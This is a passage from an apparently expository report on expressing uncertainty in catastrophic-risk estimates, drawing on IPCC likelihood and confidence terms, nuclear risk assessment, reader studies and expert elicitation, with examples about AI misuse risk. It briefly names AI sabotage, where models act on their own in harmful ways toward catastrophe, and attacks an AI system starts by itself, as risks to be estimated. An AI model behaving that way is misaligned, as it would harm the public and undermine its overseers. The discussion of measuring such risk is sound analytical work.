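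Carpenter and colleagues also propose a way to keep using numbers. One group would write detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. They would repeat the process so that fewer events remain unimagined. Their precedent is a U.S. terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. That exercise covered only losses, however, and the probabilities are harder to estimate.

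The traditional reply to Knight, which owes much to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage, is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose that releasing the developer's model brings benefits worth $10 million a year and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. On average, the release is worthwhile only if the annual probability of an attack is below 1 in 1,000. The published mean of 1 in 10,000 is well below that threshold. Once the calculation includes the hidden capability, the release is worthwhile only if the chance that the tests missed it is below 1.8%. A regulator who approves the release while insisting that nobody can put a number on hidden capabilities has acted as if the chance were that low.

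The regulator may be using a different rule, such as avoiding the worst outcome, without believing any such thing. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people would rather bet on an urn that holds equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this preference, because the chances of drawing red and black from the second urn cannot both be below 50%.

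The reply shows that omitted risks affect a decision even if nobody mentions them, but not that anyone's estimate of those risks is well founded. Lewis and colleagues sensibly accepted subjective probabilities from people with experience of the type of event, but where data were inadequate they wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to do more than set bounds. A break-even figure such as 1.8% is useful in such cases because people can discuss whether the chance is that high without agreeing on an exact value.

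### What to print beside the interval

The developer should label its range "90% credible interval, parameter uncertainty only". Beside it should be a list of what the estimate excludes, the results under other assumptions and the likely direction of each bias:

| Assumption or exclusion | Mean under the alternative | Likely bias in the published mean |
|---|---|---|
| The four steps are independent | 1 in 80, if each success raises the chance of the next to 50% | Too low |
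| Tests found every relevant capability | 1 in 910, if there is a 2% chance that they did not | Too low |
| Victims do not respond during an attack | 1 in 20,000, if they stop half of the attacks | Too high |
| No attacks that an AI system starts by itself | Not estimated | Too low |

The developer should also say which way it thinks the estimate is biased overall, since readers can't work that out by counting rows. Here the published mean is probably too low, because the first two alternatives raise it far more than the third lowers it. When the biases are harder to weigh against each other, as they were for the Lewis group, the analyst should say that the overall direction is unknown.

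The list of omissions belongs on the same page as the headline figure. The public and policymakers read the executive summary of WASH-1400 far more than the rest of the study, and Lewis and colleagues criticised the summary for not emphasising the uncertainties enough. The NRC then told its staff to distribute the study only with a copy of the critique.

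## Assigning likelihood and confidence terms

A list of omissions shows readers what an estimate leaves out, but not how good the evidence is for what it includes. IPCC authors use confidence terms, such as "medium confidence", to describe how good the evidence is, and likelihood terms, such as "very likely", to express probabilities.

### The 2010 procedure

IPCC authors still follow the guidance that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010. For each main finding, they go through five steps:

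1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. The best evidence usually comes from several independent lines of good research that point the same way.
2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high. This means agreement among scientists in the field, not among the authors. Ten studies with the same result may produce little agreement if all ten are poor.
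3. If the evidence and agreement are good enough, combine them into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.
4. If the evidence also supports a probability, and confidence is high or very high, give a likelihood term or, preferably, a numerical range or a full distribution.
5. Explain the ratings in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

The first two ratings form a grid, which determines what the authors can print.

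| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | – | – | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| Low agreement | Only the two ratings | – | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

If authors can't assign confidence or likelihood, they report the evidence and agreement ratings instead, such as "limited evidence, high agreement". The guidance has no explicit rule for the three squares with a dash, but authors generally assign confidence there when they can. It also doesn't fix a level of confidence for each square, so one team could rate robust evidence with medium agreement as high confidence and another could rate it as medium.

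The likelihood scale does have numbers, though its boundaries are fuzzy. The terms with an asterisk are optional extras.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | More than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
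| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges contain others, so an outcome with a probability of 99.5% is also "likely". Authors should use "about as likely as not" only for outcomes with a probability near 50%, not to mean that they have no idea. If the evidence is overwhelming, they can omit the terms and state the finding as fact.

Authors also rate causes and effects separately. They might have high confidence that certain cities would flood if an ice sheet collapsed, but low confidence in any estimate of how likely it is to collapse.

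### Climate sensitivity, step by step

The Sixth Assessment Report's estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity went through all five steps. The authors had four main lines of evidence:

- the physics of processes such as cloud formation
- the warming since the 19th century
- climates of the distant past
- patterns across climate models that link a model's sensitivity to something scientists can observe today

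The evidence was robust because it came from several largely independent lines, and the authors found high agreement among them, so they could assign confidence. Their confidence differed between the two ends of the range. All the lines of evidence helped to rule out a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C, but even together they could not rule out one above 5°C.

The evidence also supported probabilities. The record of recent warming and the evidence from past climates gave only one-sided limits. According to the caption to the IPCC's *Figure 7.18*, an "extremely likely" limit (probability above 95%) corresponds to one end of a "very likely" range (5th to 95th percentile). After judging all four lines of evidence together, the IPCC (2021) assigned "high confidence" to the 2°C end of the very likely range and "medium confidence" to the 5°C end. Readers can trace both ratings through the chapter's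 account of each line of evidence.

The term "medium confidence" was necessary because a likelihood given without a confidence term implies high or very high confidence. The range puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at about 5%, but there is only medium confidence in that bound. The guidance does not specify whether a planner should use 5% or something higher.

### How the guidance changed

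Earlier versions of the guidance attached numbers to confidence as well.

| Confidence | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | At least 9 in 10 | No number |
| High | 67–95% | About 8 in 10 | No number |
| Medium | 33–67% | About 5 in 10 | No number |
| Low | 5–33% | About 2 in 10 | No number |
| Very low | 5% or less | Less than 1 in 10 | No number |

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the 2000 version, the IPCC's first attempt at a common standard. The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly (2022) writes in *Uncertainty* that each chapter team adapted it to the research it was assessing, which made the results harder for readers to understand. The IPCC's Working Group III, which covers ways to cut emissions, did not use it.

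The IPCC (2005) shortened the guidance to four pages, with separate scales for evidence and agreement, for confidence, and for likelihood. The numbers in its confidence scale were the chances that a finding was correct, so a finding with "low confidence" was by definition probably wrong. The working groups chose different scales. Working Group I, on physical science, mostly used likelihood. Working Group II, on impacts, combined likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only evidence and agreement.

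In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. An "8 in 10 chance" that many ecosystems will come under stress, for example, means little if nobody has specified how many ecosystems or how much stress. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the working groups' leaders then removed the numbers from the confidence scale and required every author team to start by assessing evidence and agreement.

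A smaller change moved the IPCC away from nuclear practice. The 2005 guidance asked authors who had a full distribution to graph it, give its 5th and 95th percentiles, or do both. The 2010 guidance asks only for "a range of percentiles". The Sixth Assessment's *Summary for Policymakers* on physical science partly restored the older convention by using square brackets for 90% intervals unless the text states otherwise.

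The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for the Sixth Assessment so that its terms would match those of the Fifth. It does not appear to have replaced the guidance for the Seventh. In February 2026, it held a workshop on assessment methods in Reading, England. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for participants still cites the 2010 guidance as the source of the confidence terms, though members of the steering committee wrote it and the IPCC has not endorsed it. Expert review of Working Group I's first draft for the Seventh Assessment ran from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026), so any new rules would now reach its authors partway through their work.

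Another claim in the background material is that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood terms, partly because large language models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence alone is a weak reason, since human experts' 90% intervals often contain the truth only about half the time.

A more practical suggestion in the same document is to borrow from GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate evidence. GRADE has four levels of certainty. Randomised trials start at the top and observational studies usually start lower. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five faults: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, or signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. Miersch and Minx argue in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health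 research.

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose an updated framework for studies of what past policies achieved in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They observe that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. They propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for all relevant studies and appraise each by fixed rules, and suggest intermediate steps where no such review exists. Doing so would make two teams more likely to give the same evidence the same rating. The approach would be less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be few studies to review.

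### How authors use the terms

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and frozen regions. In the reports' summaries for policymakers, confidence terms made up between 79% and 99% of the total. The two 2019 summaries had about 11 uncertainty terms per page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the Fourth Assessment's summaries.

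The choice of term depended partly on who was writing. In the report on 1.5°C, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms. Of the report's authors with experience in Working Group I, where numerical model results are common, 42% worked on that chapter.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 authors and IPCC officials. Most treated the step from evidence and agreement to confidence as a simple conversion using the grid. Two thought confidence added something, because authors who state it take personal responsibility for the judgement. One chapter team had a consistent set of glacier data that would have supported likelihood terms, but wrote "medium confidence" because the models were fairly simple. An author admitted that the team had not done this consistently.

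In their haste, authors sometimes added the terms only after finishing a section and used "likely" in its everyday sense. The land report, for example, states that large changes in land use "will likely be necessary" to keep food production growing, but gives no sign that anyone had estimated a probability.

Low-confidence findings appeared quite often in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries. For catastrophic risks this is the most worrying pattern, because poorly understood routes to disaster are the kind of finding that gets left out. Authors explained that space was short and that governments would ask why they were reporting things they did not know. Mastrandrea and colleagues do allow low-confidence findings in "areas of major concern", but an author has to argue for including them.

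Governments approve the summaries line by line, and their delegates use the terms too. O'Reilly describes the 2021 session on the Sixth Assessment's physical science report. Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans have warmed the climate, and argued elsewhere that "dominant" was not an approved term. Germany's delegation asked why the authors had called it only "virtually certain" that land will keep warming more than the ocean surface, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variation could temporarily hide the difference. Delegates therefore have another way to delay approval when the vocabulary is fixed, although it also helps authors defend their wording.

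### Does a likelihood already include the doubts?

Suppose an outcome occurs in 95% of a set of climate model runs. An author thinks there is a 20% chance that the models share a serious flaw, in which case the outcome's probability is 50%. The author could report the model result as "very likely" and express the doubt about the models as "medium confidence". Alternatively, the author could include that doubt in the likelihood. The probability would then be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, which is "likely".

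The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich found both readings in IPCC reports, with the first more common. Most of Janzwood's interviewees also kept the two scales separate, but one thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust. The Fifth Assessment Report contains a clear case of the second reading. It called the range that covered 90% of the models' projections of warming this century "likely", not "very likely", to allow for doubts about the models.

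Under the first reading, readers have to discount the probability themselves to allow for the authors' doubts, and they aren't told by how much. Under the second, the authors have already done this, but readers can't see how large the adjustment was. Someone who doesn't know which reading applies may count the doubts twice or not at all.

Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn objected in 2015 to using separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On a Bayesian view, a person's confidence that a claim is true is the probability they give it, so a second scale for the same thing makes no sense. The objection succeeds against the 2005 scale, which defined confidence as a chance of being correct. It is much weaker against a scale that rates the evidence, because a Bayesian can accept that rating as background information about the probability. The philosopher Eric Winsberg reads confidence in a similar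 way, as a measure of how well a probability would hold up.

In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) propose a way to use confidence ratings in decisions. They represent the assessors' views as nested sets of probability distributions. The smallest set contains the assessors' best estimates. Each larger set adds less plausible distributions, so the assessors are more confident that the larger set contains the right one. A claim has high confidence if it holds for every distribution in the high-confidence set.

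Their example comes from the Fifth Assessment, which stated with medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. In one illustration that fits the published findings, every distribution in the medium-confidence set gives a probability of 10% or less of exceeding 6°C, while the highest probability in the high-confidence set is 20%. The assessment could then have reported a chance of at most 10% with medium confidence and at most 20% with high confidence.

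A decision rule Brian Hill published in 2013 bases the choice of set on the stakes. Suppose a town would lose $100 million if the sensitivity exceeded 6°C, and could prevent the loss by spending $15 million. The town considers this a modest stake and uses the medium-confidence set. The worst probability in that set is 10%, which gives an expected loss of $10 million, so the town does not pay. A country faces the same choice with every sum 1,000 times as large. It wants more confidence before taking the risk, so it uses the larger set. The worst probability in that set is 20%, which gives an expected loss of $20 billion, so the country pays the $15 billion.

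The rule needs only a ranking of confidence levels, which is all the IPCC provides, while most rival rules need a numerical weight for each level. The rule also leaves scientists to judge the evidence and decision makers to choose how cautious to be. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend that authors report some outcomes at more than one confidence level, a practice they had not found in any IPCC report. Policymakers could also say at the start which levels they need.

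The philosopher John Broome defends the standard approach, in which people estimate probabilities as best they can and then choose the action with the highest expected value. On that view, multiplying all the values by 1,000 should not change the decision. Hill's rule can also give different answers depending on how people divide up a choice. If the country consists of 1,000 such towns and each decides separately, none pays, although the national government would have paid for them all.

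Bradley and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. The published findings are compatible with many different nested sets, so someone has to choose among them. Two author teams may also mean different things by "high confidence", and there is no common scale for checking this. If each of ten findings has high confidence, the model also assigns high confidence to all ten being true. But if "high" still meant 8 in 10 and the findings were independent, the chance of all ten being true would be 11%.

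The rule has a more basic problem when applied to catastrophic risk. Because the stakes are so high, decision makers would want the very-high-confidence set, but Bradley and colleagues accept that its probabilities might be too imprecise to be informative. If the set includes every probability of extinction from 0 to 100%, assuming the worst would justify almost any precaution, regardless of the assessor's evidence.

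An assessor of catastrophic risk should give a probability that already includes all their doubts, and say that it does. The confidence rating can then describe the evidence behind the number. Readers can calculate expected harm from the probability without guessing how much to adjust it for those doubts, and can use the rating to judge how much the number might change.

### A scale that stops at 1%

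The likelihood scale is also too coarse for rare events. Its lowest category is 0–1%, so probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely". If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 5,000 in the first case and one in the second.

The likelihood term also depends on the period. An annual probability of 1 in 200, if known and constant, becomes 39% over a century, which is "about as likely as not". An annual probability of 1 in a million becomes 1 in 10,000 over a century and stays "exceptionally unlikely". An author could therefore make the first risk sound negligible or substantial just by choosing the period.

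The scale fits climate science better because many climate findings concern fairly probable outcomes. For rare disasters, IPCC authors mostly use other language. The IPCC's *Climate Change* report of 2021 states that outcomes such as ice-sheet collapse "cannot be ruled out" and belong in any risk assessment, but a planner can't tell from that phrase whether to prepare for a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

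This scale would be unusable for nuclear risk assessments because it puts very different probabilities in the same category. The NRC's guidelines of 1 in 10,000 per year for a plant's total core damage frequency and 1 in 100,000 for an increase are both "exceptionally unlikely". The AI assessor's 90% interval of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 would also fall entirely within that category.

In 2025, Wisakanto and co-workers proposed an adaptation of PRA to AI that uses finer categories, with likelihood bands based on orders of magnitude. The table compares such bands with the IPCC's terms, using examples from earlier sections.

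| Annual probability | Narrowest standard IPCC term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Very unlikely | Accident at the plant with two possible rates (1.01% next year) |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Exceptionally unlikely | The industrial accident (mean of 1 in 375) |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | Core damage at Surry from all causes, with the first earthquake study (1 in 5,800) |
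| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | Core damage at Surry from internal events (1 in 25,000) |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | The fault with an error factor of 1,000 (mean of about 6 in a million) |
| Below 1 in a million | Exceptionally unlikely | Core damage from a cable-room fire (1 in 20 million) |

Bands suit assessors who have a rough idea of a risk but couldn't defend a precise figure. However, they put a probability of 1 in 990 in the same band as 1 in 110 but in a different band from 1 in 1,010, which is almost the same probability. Ten separate risks in one band can also add up to a total in the next higher band. Bands lose the most precision when they are used in the middle of a calculation. If an attack has four steps and the analyst knows only that each one's probability lies between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole attack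 could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Analysts should calculate with numbers or distributions and assign a band only to the final result.

A band also cannot replace an interval. The AI assessor's mean of 0.8% falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the 90% interval covers six orders of magnitude. A reader who saw only the band would think the assessor was much more certain than they were.

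### What AI assessors could keep

The confidence rating would carry over to AI with little change. Evidence and agreement matter as much for cyberattacks as for ice sheets, and an assessor can rate them without a long record of accidents. GRADE's list of faults in evidence could make the ratings more specific. For example, benchmark results are indirect evidence about what criminals will do with a model, and a trial with a dozen volunteers gives an imprecise estimate of how much the model helps.

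AI risk assessments would have to drop the rule that a likelihood requires high confidence. Evidence about catastrophic AI risks is usually limited and experts disagree, so under the 2010 guidance most assessors could report only "limited evidence, low agreement". That would describe the field accurately, but nobody could use it to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The climate sensitivity assessment, which faced a milder version of this problem, included the doubtful bound and labeled it "medium confidence". That is a better precedent for AI than leaving out the number.

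Take the AI developer from the previous section, whose mean rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 910 once it allowed for a 2% chance that its tests had missed a dangerous capability. If that were its only serious doubt, its statement could read:

> We put the probability of a successful attack next year at 1 in 910, which is in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This figure accounts for our doubts about the tests. We have low confidence in the estimate (limited evidence, medium agreement).

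The traceable account would then explain each rating. The evidence is limited because no attack on this scale has happened, so the estimate relies on benchmarks and expert judgement. Agreement is medium if, say, most outside experts accept the model of the attack but dispute the 2% estimate. Despite the low confidence, the statement should also appear in the developer's summary because the possible harm is large.

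## How readers interpret probability words and ranges

A likelihood term conveys the right probability only if readers attach roughly the same number to it as the writer did. Psychologists have tested the IPCC's terms several times and found that most readers attach different numbers to them than the IPCC intended.

### The numbers readers attach to IPCC terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the report's authors intended and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each probability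 term. The table below combines the first two groups under "words only" and the last two under "range beside the word".

| Term | Official range | Median answer, words only | Median answer, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When readers saw "very unlikely" without numbers, their median answer was more than three times the official maximum of 10%, and no lower than their median answer for "unlikely". The table of definitions hardly helped with this term. Of the readers who could consult it, 52% gave a range entirely above 10%, compared with 51% of those who could not.

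The researchers had rewritten four of the sentences to get enough negative terms, which produced some awkward double negatives. Participants had to work out, for example, how probable it was that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent" if this was "very unlikely". Double negatives are easy to misread, but they probably explain little of the result, because answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term.

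A later study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Readers in every sample placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. All participants had access to the definitions, and half also saw the range beside each term. This table shows the share of answers within the official range.

| Term | Definitions in a separate table | Range also beside the word |
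|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

The separate table did so little partly because participants opened it only about one time in eight, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). Printing the range in the sentence roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme terms. Even so, 63% of the people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave an answer outside that range. Their own beliefs about the climate may have influenced them, although they were asked what the authors meant. The IPCC's overlapping ranges may also have confused them.

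Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 participants, using U.S. intelligence agencies' probability terms, whose ranges do not overlap. Participants' average correspondence with the official ranges was 66% when the sentence gave the numbers in brackets and 32% when they saw no numbers. A link to a table or a pop-up box helped much less than brackets. The intelligence ranges are less extreme than the IPCC's ("very unlikely" is 5–20%), so they were closer to what readers would have guessed without seeing the numbers.

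Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to fit how people ordinarily use the words. In British and Australian samples, this raised the share of correct answers from 26% to about 40%, even though the text contained no numbers. But the IPCC's new reports would no longer be comparable with its old ones, and "very unlikely" would cover an even wider range of probabilities, so printing the number is better for catastrophic risks.

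### Do readers separate likelihood from confidence?

Even IPCC authors have trouble separating the confidence scale from the likelihood scale. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked authors working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports what probability range they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely". Each term appeared once with "high confidence" and once with "medium confidence", both on its own and in a sentence from a report.

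| Term | Ranges within the official one, high confidence | Ranges within the official one, medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

When a likelihood term came with medium confidence, the authors gave ranges that were wider and closer to 50%. They were apparently adjusting the likelihood for weak evidence, although the official range for a term is the same at every level of confidence. This is partly understandable, because their guidance normally reserves likelihood terms for findings with high confidence. Other climate researchers also combine confidence and likelihood. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not".

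If an AI developer reports a probability of 1 in 910 with "low confidence", readers may therefore move the figure towards 50%, which would make it far too high. The sample statement in the previous section is meant to prevent this by adding that the figure already accounts for the developer's doubts. Developers should test this wording on readers before relying on it.

### Ranges and trust

Most experiments suggest that organisations lose little trust by admitting uncertainty, provided that they give numbers. Organisations sometimes leave out ranges because they fear losing trust.

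*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes a first experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Trust in the figure they read averaged 4.5 out of 7 among those who saw it alone and 4.3 among those who also saw a numerical range, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust fell to 3.5 when the text instead added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

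*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it, while a vague caveat lowered trust in both. A second study found much the same for forecasts of deaths.

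Other results conflict. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths. But in an experiment with 1,174 Americans described by Stanford University (2019), more people reported high trust in scientists when a forecast of sea-level rise included both a best case and a worst case. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

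The kind of uncertainty reported may matter more than whether any is reported. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting uncertainty about the scientific consensus had a small negative effect of 0.12. Publishing each expert's estimate beside the pooled figure could therefore reduce credibility slightly, but not enough to justify hiding the disagreement.

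Readers may notice a range without noticing its width. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, which did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. But even the widest range extended less than 10% either side of the estimate, and readers had nothing to compare it with. People can use the width when a task calls for it. When Budescu and colleagues printed a narrower range beside "very likely" in 2009, participants' own ranges were typically 11 percentage points wide instead of 23. An assessor whose interval covers several orders of magnitude could make the width harder to miss by adding, for example, that the top is 100 times the bottom.

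### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey similar probabilities but leave different impressions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, participants put "unlikely" at 24% and "a small possibility" at 19%. But when completing a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who read that it was "unlikely" gave a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

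"Unlikely" also made the outcome seem more extreme and the science less settled. In one experiment, participants saw a graph of projected sea-level rise. When asked for an example of an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose a value that no model had produced, but only 11% did so for "a small possibility". In another experiment, participants read an IPCC projection that warming would reach 3°C and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the projection was described as "unlikely", 59 when it was given "a small probability" and 62 when it was given a "10–33% probability".

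The effect on concern is less clear. The wording did not affect concern in the experiment about 3°C of warming, but "a small probability" raised it in a later one. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". When people should prepare for a catastrophe, "a small probability" is the safer phrase.

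The order of words and numbers also affects how readers interpret a probability. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which both "unlikely" and "unlikely (20% chance)" led people to think of outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, but "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. This is a good reason to put the number first.

### Formats for very small probabilities

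Words work even less well for probabilities far below 1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies of medical terms and found that people took "rare" to mean about 10% on average. European drug regulators use the word for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, so the average reader overestimated the risk at least a hundredfold. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* notes that people also attach a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is severe.

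Numbers avoid this problem, but each format has weaknesses. These are two of the mean core damage frequencies for the Surry reactor, per year:

| Format | Internal events | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in X | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Percentage | 0.0040% | 0.0011% |
| Fixed denominator | 40 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Scientific notation | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Small percentages are hard to read because the reader has to count zeros. In a 1997 study of women's understanding of mammography, Lisa Schwartz and co-workers found that only about a fifth could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. "1 in X" is easier to picture but can confuse readers because a larger X means a smaller risk. In 1999, David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked women which of two risks was greater. When both risks had a denominator of 1,000, 73% answered correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks were written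 as "1 in X". Scientific notation is compact and suits engineers, but the tenfold difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ is easy to miss.

Frequencies can also make a risk feel larger. In 2000, Paul Slovic and co-workers asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those told that such patients had a 20% chance of violence. No format is neutral, so an assessor should use one throughout. A fixed denominator is best for comparing several risks, and "1 in X" is adequate for a single figure.

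### Language models as writers of risk summaries

Language models now draft and summarise many reports, so their choice of words also matters. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested nine models. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability, such as 8%, 6% and 12%. It chose one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The events included floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights.

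Most models usually chose the same words when given the same numbers again. The researchers also scored whether stronger words went with higher values. A perfect score was 1, and models lost points for never using some of the terms. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however spread out the estimates were. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

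The uncertainty result reflects less badly on the models than it first appears to. For a probability near 50%, the 90% interval extended about 12 percentage points either side of the centre in the most uncertain case and 3 in the least. Neither width is close to "completely uncertain", and no official scale links those widths to the seven phrases. GPT-5.4's score also rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the distribution. The lowest probability they tested was centred on 5%, so the study provides no evidence about how models describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. Most of the nine models were small, and newer ones may do better.

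A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the model copy the probability and interval unchanged. If the summary also needs a likelihood term, a program can look it up in a fixed table, so that the same probability always gets the same word.

### "Very low" in a developer's report

AI developers often rate risk in words alone. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in harmful ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", though not entirely negligible, and gave no probability or range for the phrase.

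One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, a thousandfold difference in expected harm. The rating also doesn't specify a time period, so readers can't tell whether it covers one year or the entire time the models are in use.

Anthropic could fairly object that a figure such as 1 in 910 would suggest precision it doesn't have, because its conclusion rests on arguments about the models' behaviour and safeguards. But it could still give a wide range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year (very low)", which would imply little precision and still rule out 1 in 100. If the company could not rule out 1 in 100, readers would need to know that before accepting "very low".

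## Disclosing how expert judgements were obtained

If Anthropic replaced "very low" with a numerical range, readers would still need to know where the range came from. If it came from a panel, they would need to know who the experts were, what the organisers asked them and how an analyst turned the answers into one figure. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that recommendations on almost every choice of method lack empirical support, so readers can't assume that the organisers used the best method.

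### Two panels with the same mean

Suppose an AI developer has a safeguard meant to stop criminals from using its model in a major cyberattack. The annual probability of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 if the safeguard works and 1 in 100 if it doesn't. Two panels of four experts estimate the probability that the safeguard works.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's probability that the safeguard works | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 99%, 99%, 99%, 3% |
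| Each expert's mean annual probability of an attack | 1 in 388 for all four | 1 in 5,000 for three, 1 in 103 for the fourth |
| Mean of the linear pool | 1 in 388 | 1 in 388 |
| Median of the linear pool | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% credible interval of the linear pool | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Mean of the logarithmic pool | 1 in 388 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Mean of the linear pool if the fourth expert had declined | 1 in 388 | 1 in 5,000 |

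If a developer published only the linear pool's mean, median and interval, readers could not tell the two panels apart, even though the panels call for different responses. Panel A's experts agree that nobody knows whether the safeguard works, so the obvious next step is to test it. Panel B's experts each think the question is nearly settled. A regulator should ask the fourth expert why they are so sure the safeguard fails, since they may have found a way around it or misread the question.

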